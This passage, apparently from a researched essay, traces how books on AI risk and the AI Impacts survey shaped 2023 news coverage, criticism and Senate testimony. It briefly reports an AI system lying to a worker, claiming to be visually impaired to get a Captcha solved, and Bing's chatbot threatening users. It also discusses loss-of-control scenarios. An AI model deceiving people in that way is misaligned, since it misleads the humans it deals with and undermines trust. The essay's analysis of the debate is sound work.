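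The design magazine Dezeen quoted a 2021 lecture in which the speaker warned that putting the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine creates "a conflict that we are bound to lose". The speaker is almost certainly Russell, whose Reith Lectures the BBC broadcast on the radio that December.

Comparing AI to aliens was also popular. On 24 March *The New York Times* published *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, an essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two campaigners against the harms of social media, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). They wrote that humanity had "summoned an alien intelligence", but did not mention an announced arrival date or an out-of-office reply, the details that would point to Russell's version. Like Russell, they described how social media algorithms damage society by selecting posts for engagement, but Harris and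 Raskin had been campaigning on that subject for years. Their main fear, unlike his, was that AI could take control of human culture through its command of language, "without shooting anyone".

The historian Niall Ferguson was unusually open about where he had met the argument. In a 2023 column carried by Financial Advisor, he quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and recalled an earlier warning from Yudkowsky that he had found while researching his own book *Doom*. The *New York Times* explainer also traced the fears to Yudkowsky. It said his online posts had created a community of believers and played key roles in the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. The explainer mentioned none of the four books.

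### How a survey became "half of AI researchers"

The item that spread furthest was a figure from the survey Samuel cited, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Katja Grace, who had gone through *Superintelligence* chapter by chapter in public, ran the survey with Ben Weinstein-Raun. Between June and August 2022 they contacted about 4,271 people who had published the previous year at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They received 738 responses (17%), some of them incomplete.

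Three of the questions were about catastrophe. The first row of the table is about a future in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the survey asked | People who answered | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the long-run effect on humanity to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 559 | 5% |
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 149 | 5% |
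| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause extinction or such disempowerment? | 162 | 10% |

The 10% is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. In a post announcing the results, Grace (2022) called the higher figure "weirdly more" than the lower one. AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be chance, since different people had answered the two questions, or that the more specific story may have felt more probable because it was easier to picture, a well-known error in judging probabilities. Chance is quite plausible, since people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them give a different answer.

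The press chose the 10% figure. Harari and his co-authors opened their essay by asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say it has a 10% chance of crashing. Others then left out more of the claim's details as they repeated it.

| Version | Whose opinion | The outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Half of the 162 people who answered | Extinction or similar disempowerment, because people cannot control AI |
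| Harari and colleagues | Half of "over 700" academics and researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, from AI |
| Harris's website, as quoted by a fact-checker | Half of AI researchers | Extinction, because people cannot control AI |
| Max Tegmark in TIME, as quoted by the same fact-checker | Half of AI researchers | Extinction, from AI |
| TIME's glossary | 738 researchers, "on average" | Extinction, because people cannot control AI |

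Harari and his co-authors also described the respondents as the people "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts had chosen them because they had published at a conference, regardless of who employed them. On 17 April, 24 days after the essay appeared, a columnist at the South African site Stuff (2023) repeated both its figure and its aeroplane comparison.

AI Impacts' list of notable citations of the survey, last updated in late May 2023, has nine press articles and interviews, five in *The New York Times* and one each in Bloomberg, Vox, *The Economist* and Politico. One of the nine is Ezra Klein's interview with Kelsey Piper, who wrote the 2018 Vox explainer.

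Hardly any of this attention went to the question that tested the older arguments most directly. AI Impacts showed respondents Russell's passage about Midas and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. 4% said it was not a real problem, and 14% said it was real but unimportant. The other 82% thought it at least moderately important, including 21% who placed it among the most important problems in the field. Respondents were less sure that it was urgent, and 40% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Reporters could have used these answers, which did not require anyone to guess the odds of extinction, to show that many researchers took Russell's argument seriously.

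### The fact-checkers' objection and Grace's reply

By early May, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, had published a fact-check of the claim that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk. Sundin (2023) recommended it on 9 May in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. He argued that the figure depended on the answers of about 81 people, because only 162 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted (4%) had answered the question about control. He also complained that campaigners had picked the more frightening of two similar questions and ignored the hopeful answers. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one.

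Sundin also disliked the aeroplane comparison. Nobody in 2023 had built a superintelligence or had a blueprint for one, so he said the survey was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets.

Grace responded in AI Impacts' *FAQ* to the complaint about response rates. The *FAQ* mostly covers a larger survey from 2023 but describes the same method. AI Impacts showed each question to a random subset of respondents so that it could include more questions. Respondents had not skipped the extinction questions. In 2023, an average of 96% of the people who saw a question answered it.

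This reply refutes the objection based on the 4% figure. A random group of 162 can represent all 738 respondents without bias, though less precisely. If half of the group gives a particular answer, the usual margin of error is about eight percentage points, so between 42% and 58% of all the respondents would probably have given it.

The people who ignored the invitation are a bigger problem, because they chose not to respond. The share of contacted researchers who would give a figure of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 9%, if all of these people would have answered below 10%, to about 91%, if none of them would have. The real share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the survey alone can't show where it lies.

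Grace had some evidence that worried researchers were not unusually likely to reply. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. That year, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. In 2022 she had tried sending invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Between 8% and 9% of people replied to the first messages whichever logos they saw, though she warned that this was not a careful experiment.

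She also admitted to weaknesses that matter more for the headlines. Experts give inconsistent answers when a question changes slightly. Nobody knows how many had literal extinction in mind rather than permanent disempowerment, and some wrote comments about other dangers. A 2023 study by Karger and colleagues found that one group's estimates of extinction fell almost a million-fold when the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that only one study had found the effect, and that someone who meant a minuscule chance would enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%. Her reply is reasonable, but an estimate that may change so much with the wording is a poor basis for an analogy about boarding a plane.

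The claim about half of researchers was closer to the data than Sundin acknowledged. On the question with 559 answers, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 25% gave it no chance. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of that survey's framing as well. A newspaper could have accurately written in 2023 that about half of the machine-learning researchers who replied put the chance of something as bad as extinction at 10% or more, but it would also have needed to explain that most of those contacted had not replied.

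The survey also makes Ord's influence harder to trace, because *The Precipice* gave the same figure for AI, 1 in 10. A reporter who wrote in 2023 that AI had a 10% chance of ending humanity might have taken the number from Ord, from Carlsmith's revised estimate, or from the survey. Only a phrase such as "half of researchers" clearly identifies AI Impacts as the source. Ord's estimate is not fully independent of the 2022 survey, because he relied partly on its 2016 edition.

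Another survey was used in a similar way, but less widely. On 3 May, Fortune (2023) reported a Stanford survey in which 36% of researchers said that giving AI important decisions could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Stanford had reprinted the result from a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who work on language and computers. The 36% had agreed, some only weakly, that such a catastrophe was plausible this century, which is a much weaker claim than saying it was likely.

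### What reporters used instead of the books

Some of the year's most alarming language came from new statements. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the one-sentence statement of 30 May and was surprised by the coverage. He noted in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that *The New York Times* and the BBC had both put "extinction" in their headlines. He did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, and had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, deserved serious attention. The headline writers were using the statement's own word and did not need Ord or Bostrom as a source for it.

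Reporters also took examples from the behavior of AI systems. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot abused and threatened some of its users, and TIME used that episode to explain the shoggoth. An explainer in *The New York Times* described a test in which an AI system hired a person online to solve a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the person asked whether it was a robot, the system replied that it was a human with a visual impairment. The explainer also covered AutoGPT, a project that gives a chatbot a goal and lets it act online, and reported that AutoGPT tended to get stuck in endless loops.

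The Captcha test had an advantage for reporters over Bostrom's treacherous turn because it had happened. But it is much weaker evidence than a treacherous turn would be, because the system told one lie to finish one task, in an experiment that researchers had set up to look for such behaviour. Concluding from this that an AI might hide its goals for years still requires an argument like Bostrom's, which the *New York Times* explainer did not include.

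Two Bloomberg columnists who cover technology gave direct evidence of what they had been reading. In Bloomberg's *Books we read in 2023 to prepare us for the future* (2024), Dave Lee and Parmy Olson recommended six books:

- *The Worlds I See*, a memoir by the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li
- *Your Face Belongs to Us*, Kashmir Hill's investigation of a facial recognition company
- *Going Infinite*, Michael Lewis's account of the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried
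- *Blood in the Machine*, Brian Merchant's history of the Luddites
- Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*
- George Orwell's *1984*

None of the four older books on AI risk is on the list. Lee admitted that he had never read Asimov before that year, and said *I, Robot*, a story collection from 1950, showed how intelligent machines could go wrong in unpredictable ways. Bostrom and Russell teach the same lesson. The list is only modest evidence against the books' influence, because it covers two people, end-of-year lists favour new titles, and either columnist could have read *Superintelligence* years earlier.

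A reader who asked ChatGPT for advice would have been more likely to hear of Bostrom. In January 2023 the website Five Books asked it for the best books on AI. Frost and Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, report that its choices included *Superintelligence* and Russell's textbook. The interviewers brought up *Human Compatible* themselves, as one of the site's books of the year for 2019. ChatGPT said it had chosen books for their popularity and critical acclaim. It called *Superintelligence* clear and accessible, though some readers had disagreed. The answer suggests that the book was prominent in ChatGPT's training data.

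### Attempts to study the coverage

Nerlich's database search is the closest thing to a count of how common an example was, which individual articles can't show. She looked for recurring people and themes in the British articles. Ray Kurzweil, who wrote a popular book on the "singularity", stopped appearing in them after 2007, but Bostrom still appeared. From 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees and his new centre at Cambridge, which some tabloids called the centre for "Terminator studies", dominated the coverage for some time.

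Her search required the phrase "existential risk", so it favoured articles by people who already knew the specialists' vocabulary and missed those that mentioned only extinction or killer robots. She also did not count how many articles named each book, which would be a more direct test of the books' use.

In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) chose British news articles from important moments in the debate and studied their language, the voices they promoted or left out, and the interests behind them. Close reading can reveal a slant that a database search would miss, but it cannot measure how widespread the slant is. Her account of the background repeats a claim that *Superintelligence* so influenced Elon Musk that he gave $10 million to "Bostrom's Future of Life Institute". This overstates Bostrom's role, since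 the institute was not his and his own centre received only a small part of the money.

TIME's glossary left out "P(doom)", a term that has lasted. It means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and Eisikovits mentioned in 2023 that executives and safety researchers were offering theirs. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, brought such estimates to a far larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. *The New York Times* had cited the survey behind the figure in five pieces in the spring of 2023, but many of these people had evidently missed it or forgotten it.

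## The experts reporters quoted in 2023, and the objection that they were too few

The older works also reached the press through the experts reporters quoted in 2023. Some of these experts had written the books, and others had read them. The readers often carried more weight because they ran AI companies or had built the technology.

### Authors as contacts

Bostrom and Tegmark were useful to reporters because they had stories to tell. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study from before ChatGPT, quotes a humanities scholar who praised the "wonderful stories" in their books. The scholar said these stories made superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but the easiest danger to describe is not necessarily the greatest.

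In 2023, reporters usually called an author for a more immediate reason than a book. Tegmark spoke to Reuters on 31 March because his institute had organised the pause letter. *Setting the AI Agenda*, a study of the Swedish debate by Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), describes him as a physics professor whom the national media sometimes recruit as an expert. It mentions the letter but not *Life 3.0*. A broadcast could also serve as a credential, as when the philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), cited Russell's BBC Reith Lectures as evidence that he was not a fringe figure.

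Yudkowsky had no book on AI risk from a major publisher. He called for a shutdown of AI development in TIME on 29 March, and later that year *The Guardian* quoted him in a headline, "Everyone on Earth could fall over dead in the same second". Reporters often credited Bostrom with the paperclip story, but they could do that without interviewing him. Ord had given interviews about *The Precipice* in 2020, when it was new.

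### Readers with greater standing

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Geoffrey Hinton dominate the British coverage that Horváthová studied. None of them wrote any of the older works, but Musk and Altman had publicly praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* years earlier, as had Bill Gates. On 29 March 2023, the *Daily Mail* named Musk, Altman and Gates in an article about whether AI could destroy humanity, which also used Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment.

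Altman praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a 2015 blog post, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the "doomer" canon inspired him to found the company. The dates fit, but the post doesn't show why he founded it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a broader claim in November 2024. He wrote that ideas from the site had heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, and that *Superintelligence* had strongly influenced Musk. Habryka has an obvious interest in the claim. He also treats the book as largely a product of LessWrong's ideas, so his account can't separate Bostrom's influence on Musk from the forum's.

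Yoshua Bengio gave a much fuller account of his own case in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, which he published on 12 August 2023, partly to correct a BBC headline of 31 May that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had never said so to the BBC or anyone else. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* as a preprint and understood its argument intellectually, but had not absorbed it emotionally. For most of his career, AI research had seemed so far from human abilities that he gave no thought to its harmful uses. He now believed he had paid too little attention to the risk of "losing control to superhuman AIs".

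ChatGPT unsettled Yoshua Bengio, who told TIME in August 2023 that he had a "visceral" reaction to it and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust. When WNYC Studios asked him that year how the pause letter came about, he began with "the unexpected and rapid rise" in the abilities of ChatGPT and then GPT-4. He later became more concerned as he read more on the topic, according to the notes to *Podcast with Yoshua Bengio on why AI labs are playing dice*, an interview by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

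This order of events makes sense because *Human Compatible* did not present the danger as close, so a reader could accept the whole book and carry on with his research. Bengio already knew the argument about danger when ChatGPT changed his mind about the timing.

ChatGPT alone did not determine Bengio's conclusion, since other leading researchers saw the same system and drew a different one. In June 2023 a group of AI scientists including Nuria Oliver, Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter published *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential* in The Conversation. They called "super AI" an even more speculative concept than general AI. So Russell's book plausibly shaped how Bengio interpreted ChatGPT, though he credits his change of heart mainly to the technology.

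Hinton's account is similar to Bengio's but mentions less reading. When he left Google, he told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or more, but no longer thought so. He had agreed with Bostrom since at least 2015 that such machines would be hard to control. Like Bengio, he changed his estimate of when they would arrive, and he attributed the change to the progress of the systems, not to a book.

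By the time reporters regularly quoted Bengio, he was making an argument very similar to the one in the books. In Lovely's summary, Bengio argued that future human-level AI could improve its own abilities and become, in effect, a new and more intelligent species, which is close to Bostrom's intelligence explosion. Lovely added that humans have driven hundreds of other species extinct, a point much like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. Reporters who quoted Bengio could pass on the substance of *Superintelligence* in the words of someone who had helped invent modern AI.

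Bengio could also revise his views in later interviews, whereas the text of a published book stayed the same. In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that he initially had "no notion of how we could fix the problem". His work at LawZero, the research organisation he founded, had since made him very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals.

### Counting the sources

No published count shows how often reporters in 2023 quoted each of these people. The available counts measure neighbouring things.

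| Who counted | Material | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues, as reported by Horváthová | British coverage of AI, first eight months of 2018 | 33% of sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from academia and six times as many as from government; 12% of articles mentioned Musk |
| Horváthová | 196 articles in 33 British newspapers, from ChatGPT's release to 30 May 2023, with five read closely | The five articles cite only men from rich Western countries |
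| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion pieces about AI, 2000 to October 2023 | 11 were mainly about long-term risk, 31 about short-term risk and 32 about neither |

The reliance on industry therefore predates ChatGPT by more than four years. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports another count in which company researchers outnumbered academics. Only 6% of the experts in that count were women.

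Horváthová's result about the five articles is striking but weakly supported. She chose the articles to cover the range of the debate, not at random, and most of the 196 articles mentioned existential risk only in passing. She acknowledges that she began the project because she had noticed, and disliked, the attention newspapers gave to "distant apocalyptic futures".

The Swedish study shows the concentration most clearly. Bruinsma and colleagues searched a press archive, found 318 opinion articles that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics from different disciplines then sorted these by hand, counting an article as long-term only if hypothetical or existential dangers were part of its core argument.

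Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term articles and co-wrote two more with people from industry. No politician or campaigning organisation wrote any. Computer scientists were the largest group of academic authors, but none of them wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11. The study does not name the mathematician, but it is very probably Olle Häggström of Chalmers University of Technology, because the study elsewhere describes him as a leading voice in the Swedish debate.

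So in Sweden a few persistent people did supply much of the argument about extinction. But that argument took up only 15% of the opinion pieces, and after ChatGPT's release, articles on short-term risk increased faster than those on long-term risk. One of the study's authors had co-written two of the 74 articles, including one headlined (in translation) "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", and another coder classified both.

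### The case against the coverage

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, made the complaint before most of the coverage existed. WIRED published her article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She described effective altruism as a movement of mostly white men based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, and argued that it was driving the AI research agenda and had gained alarming influence.

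Later critics added detail about how the influence works. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe overlapping groups that have merged into one community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They say four activities hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In the introduction, they imagine a student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and later notices that the same community is shaping what journalists and policymakers think.

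Several sources a reporter might have consulted in 2023 fit this description, including the forum LessWrong, the career advice group 80,000 Hours and the forecasting group AI Impacts. Even Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox explainer, has described a large, early overlap between effective altruists and the "rationalists" around Yudkowsky. A reporter who read an explainer, looked up a survey and phoned a safety researcher could count three sources when all three relied on the same few writers for the argument. Their agreement would then be much weaker evidence than it seemed. The AI Impacts survey is a partial exception, because ordinary machine learning researchers answered it, though members of the community wrote the questions.

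Money also connects these groups. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies press coverage of technology, names the three largest funders as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she complains that reporters rarely mentioned them. She notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, so it was no longer a small non-profit when it lobbied for regulation. Horváthová found the same omission in a small sample, where all five articles she studied mention people or institutions involved with effective altruism but none mentions the movement.

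Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say in each story who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. She does not ask them to ignore such people. Her request seems fair, and a good reporter would give the same details about a think tank on any other subject.

She also explains why editors were willing to publish warnings about AI. A *Guardian* journalist reported that an article on the worst cases for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion article on the best cases. The investor Ian Hogarth's essay on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Roe and Perkins, whose study both Weiss-Blatt and Horváthová cite, found that 37% of British headlines about AI in early 2023 warned of impending danger, while 13% were about helpful or otherwise positive uses.

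The most serious part of the charge is that the coverage displaced discussion of existing harms. The Oxford scholars Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) answered Hinton on 15 May by asking people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to harms that experts had been reporting for years. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar case in *Scientific American*. In June, *Nature*'s editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took their side. It argued that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that the doomsday story lets "a homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominate the conversation.

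In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words* (2024), the journalist Karen Hao explained one way this could happen. Many AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing a system from going rogue, while the public takes it to cover privacy, bias and disinformation. A company can truthfully say it invests heavily in safety and leave people with the impression that it is dealing with all of these. Hao feared that regulators would write the industry's definition into law.

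The objection has persisted beyond the news coverage that prompted it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) warns against treating superintelligence as inevitable. Bareis and colleagues call Bostrom and Ord "controversial academics" who have opened the way for alarmist claims in scientific debate. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the point more gently, arguing that researchers who built their own intellectual world avoided academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

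The critics disagree, however, about what the coverage did. Nature said talk of doomsday weakens the arguments for regulation. Weiss-Blatt blames it for a wave of "stringent AI bills and policies". Both could be partly right, if fear produced strict proposals about future systems and neglect of present ones, but neither shows this.

### Critics in print and scientists in agreement

Critics of the extinction story had plenty of access to the press, including prominent outlets such as *Nature* and *Scientific American*. Two of Horváthová's five articles are by sceptics. The novelist Stephen Marche, in *The Guardian*, called the talk of extinction silly and a distraction, and two Oxford professors argued in *The Times* that humans were still in control. CJR noted that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* included Bender's scorn for "AI bros" in its news story on the extinction statement.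 Gebru and her colleagues published a reply to the pause letter.

These cases show that the critics were heard, but they don't refute the claim that the people issuing warnings set the terms of the debate. In most of them, reporters treated the warning as the news and quoted the critic in response. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) lists activists, academics, ordinary citizens and charities among the people good AI reporting should include. A debate between two groups of professors doesn't meet that standard, even when editors give both sides equal space.

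A second reply is that the concern had spread well beyond the original circle. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) counted more than 100 AI professors among the people who raised the alarm in May. Even if the network supplied the argument, it could not make these professors accept it.

Price also argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, engineers warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might threaten everyone, Price suggested a limit no higher than the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights.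 He argued that anyone who dismisses the worry has the burden of showing that the risk is below some such level, and he thought Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to do so.

Price's rule might forbid almost anything, since a sufficiently terrible outcome would justify caution however unlikely it was. He replied that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are expert judgements, and part of the dispute is whether the experts reached them independently. Price belongs to the circle under discussion, since he founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, who is on Weiss-Blatt's list of funders. That doesn't make his rule wrong, and he grants that major figures are on both sides.

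The third reply denies that one concern must displace the other. Häggström, whose own sympathies are mostly with the safety researchers, set out the logic in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). If attention to AI's effects on society is a fixed quantity, every article about extinction costs an article about bias. If stories about extinction make people more interested in the whole subject, some of the new interest may reach bias too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newspapers print 100 articles a month on the harms of AI, 20 of them about extinction and 80 about present harms, and that extinction then rises to 60:

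| Total articles after the rise | About extinction | About present harms | Change in present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | −40 |
| 140 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 200 | 60 | 140 | +60 |

Coverage of present harms falls only if the total number of articles grows by less than the 40 extra articles about extinction. We need evidence to tell which row is closest to what happened in 2023. Häggström cites a 2023 study by Grunewald, who looked at several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics and found a substantial increase in the rest of the year after that spring's two open letters. ChatGPT was spreading at the same time, so the letters may not have caused the increase. The Swedish opinion pieces also suggest an increase, but ChatGPT's spread could explain that too.

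Häggström found that calls for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though he had expected them from both. Hinton, for example, ranked a takeover by machines as a more serious threat than discrimination, but said in the same sentence that people must confront discrimination urgently.

### Testing for distraction

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

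The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. If stories about extinction distract people from immediate harms, those who have just read such stories should rate these harms lower than those who have read nothing.

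The table gives the difference between those two groups. The adjusted p-value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Effect of headlines about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
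| | 3 (1–5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1–5) | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 (1–5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 (1–10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 (1–10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1–10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction. Of the seven results on immediate harms, only a drop of 0.42 in the second study suggests that the headlines distracted people from those harms. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. The third study's unadjusted figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3. The true effect on that rating could therefore be anything from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale, so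 any distraction would be small.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read. The University of Zurich described the study as the first to provide systematic data on the question, though Häggström mentions a 2023 experiment by Friedrich in which people became more supportive of work on present harms after reading about AI safety.

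Hoes and Gilardi measured readers' opinions after a few minutes with five headlines. Nature and Gebru also worried about, among other things, research money, regulators' agendas and whom officials invite. Even if a newspaper reader can hold two worries at once, a minister has limited time. The experiment is good evidence against the popular form of the objection, that frightening stories make the public forget about bias and jobs, but it provides little evidence about what happened in ministries.

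Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If apocalyptic headlines leave people's priorities much as they were, critics have less reason to fear them, and the writers of the older books had less to gain from them. The online panic of September 2026, ten months after the paper, suggests that this can change quickly.

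### Books published since

Yudkowsky acquired the missing credential, a book, in September 2025, when he and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Reporters can now introduce him as the author of a book whose title states its conclusion, and Soares, who was little known outside the field in 2023, has become an obvious person to interview. The book also states the argument more recently than *Superintelligence*, which predates language models like ChatGPT.

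The critics have written books too. Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* in 2025, and Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, came out the same year. Weiss-Blatt's Freethink article is drawn from a forthcoming book. An editor who wants to quote an author on each side can now find one.

Most of these writers had press attention before their books came out. Reporters were quoting Yudkowsky and Bender in the spring of 2023, and Marketplace interviewed Hao as a journalist a year before her book appeared. Bostrom's fame among general readers, however, largely followed *Superintelligence*. The newer books may lead reporters to keep contacting their authors for longer.

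## What legislators and witnesses cited, May to September 2023

Legislators heard from some of the same experts that reporters quoted, but hearing records make borrowing easier to trace. A Senate witness submits a written statement, reads out a shorter one and then answers questions, so a reader can follow an example from a book to a witness and then to a senator. The clearest case is Russell's appearance before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Russell reused at least five passages from *Human Compatible* in his written and spoken statements. Blumenthal repeated two of them, and neither man mentioned the book aloud.

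### From the book to the witness

Russell spoke third at the hearing, after Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he discussed the cash value of AI, Turing's warning, the alien email and the King Midas problem in quick succession. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) covered the same topics at greater length and added the story of Rutherford and Szilard.

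| Passage | *Human Compatible* (2019) | Written testimony | Spoken statement | Senator who used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email from aliens | Arrival in 30–50 years; out-of-office reply | Arrival in 50 years; humanity is now "back in the office" | No date; humanity is now "back in the office" | Blumenthal |
| Rutherford and Szilard | Full story | Full story, partly in the same words | Absent | Blumenthal, without Szilard |
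| Value of human-level AI | About $13,500 trillion | About $14 quadrillion | At least $14 quadrillion | None |
| Turing in 1951 | Manchester lecture and BBC talk | Manchester lecture | Manchester lecture, in paraphrase | None |
| King Midas problem | The myth, then cancer trials and oceans | The name, with social media as the example | The name, with social media as the example | None |

Russell clearly drew on his own 2019 book in his written testimony. He stated the lesson of the Rutherford story in the book's sentence about betting against human ingenuity, adding only that enormous resources were now going into AI. He also repeated the book's definition of an intelligent machine and its name for the usual way of building one, the "standard model".

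Russell stated the cash value more firmly to the senators than in his book. The book put it at $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion, and warned that he was calculating in "very crude terms". He rounded this to $14 quadrillion for the senators and added "at least", which turned a rough estimate into a minimum. The calculation does not support a minimum, because a discount rate of 10% instead of 5% would bring the figure below $7 quadrillion.

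Russell changed the alien email story more. In 2019 it was a joke about people ignoring a warning. In July 2023 he gave it a happier ending, in which humanity has returned to the office and read the message. As evidence, his written testimony cited the extinction statement of 30 May, which all three of the day's witnesses had signed. The new ending let him thank legislators for their attention and tell them that there was still time to act.

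Neither of Russell's statements mentions gorillas or the machine that disables its off switch so that it can fetch the coffee, which are among the book's best-known illustrations. A politician who used one of these later in the year did not get it from his testimony.

### Forty-four notes

Russell's written testimony has 44 notes, and four of them name *Human Compatible*:

- Note 22 cites its fourth chapter on unemployment, along with books by two economists.
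- Note 38 recommends it on "enfeeblement", people's growing dependence on machines.
- Note 41 cites it for scenarios in which people lose control of AI, together with *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and a paper that Russell wrote with Andrew Critch.
- Note 43 cites it for research on machines that learn what people want.

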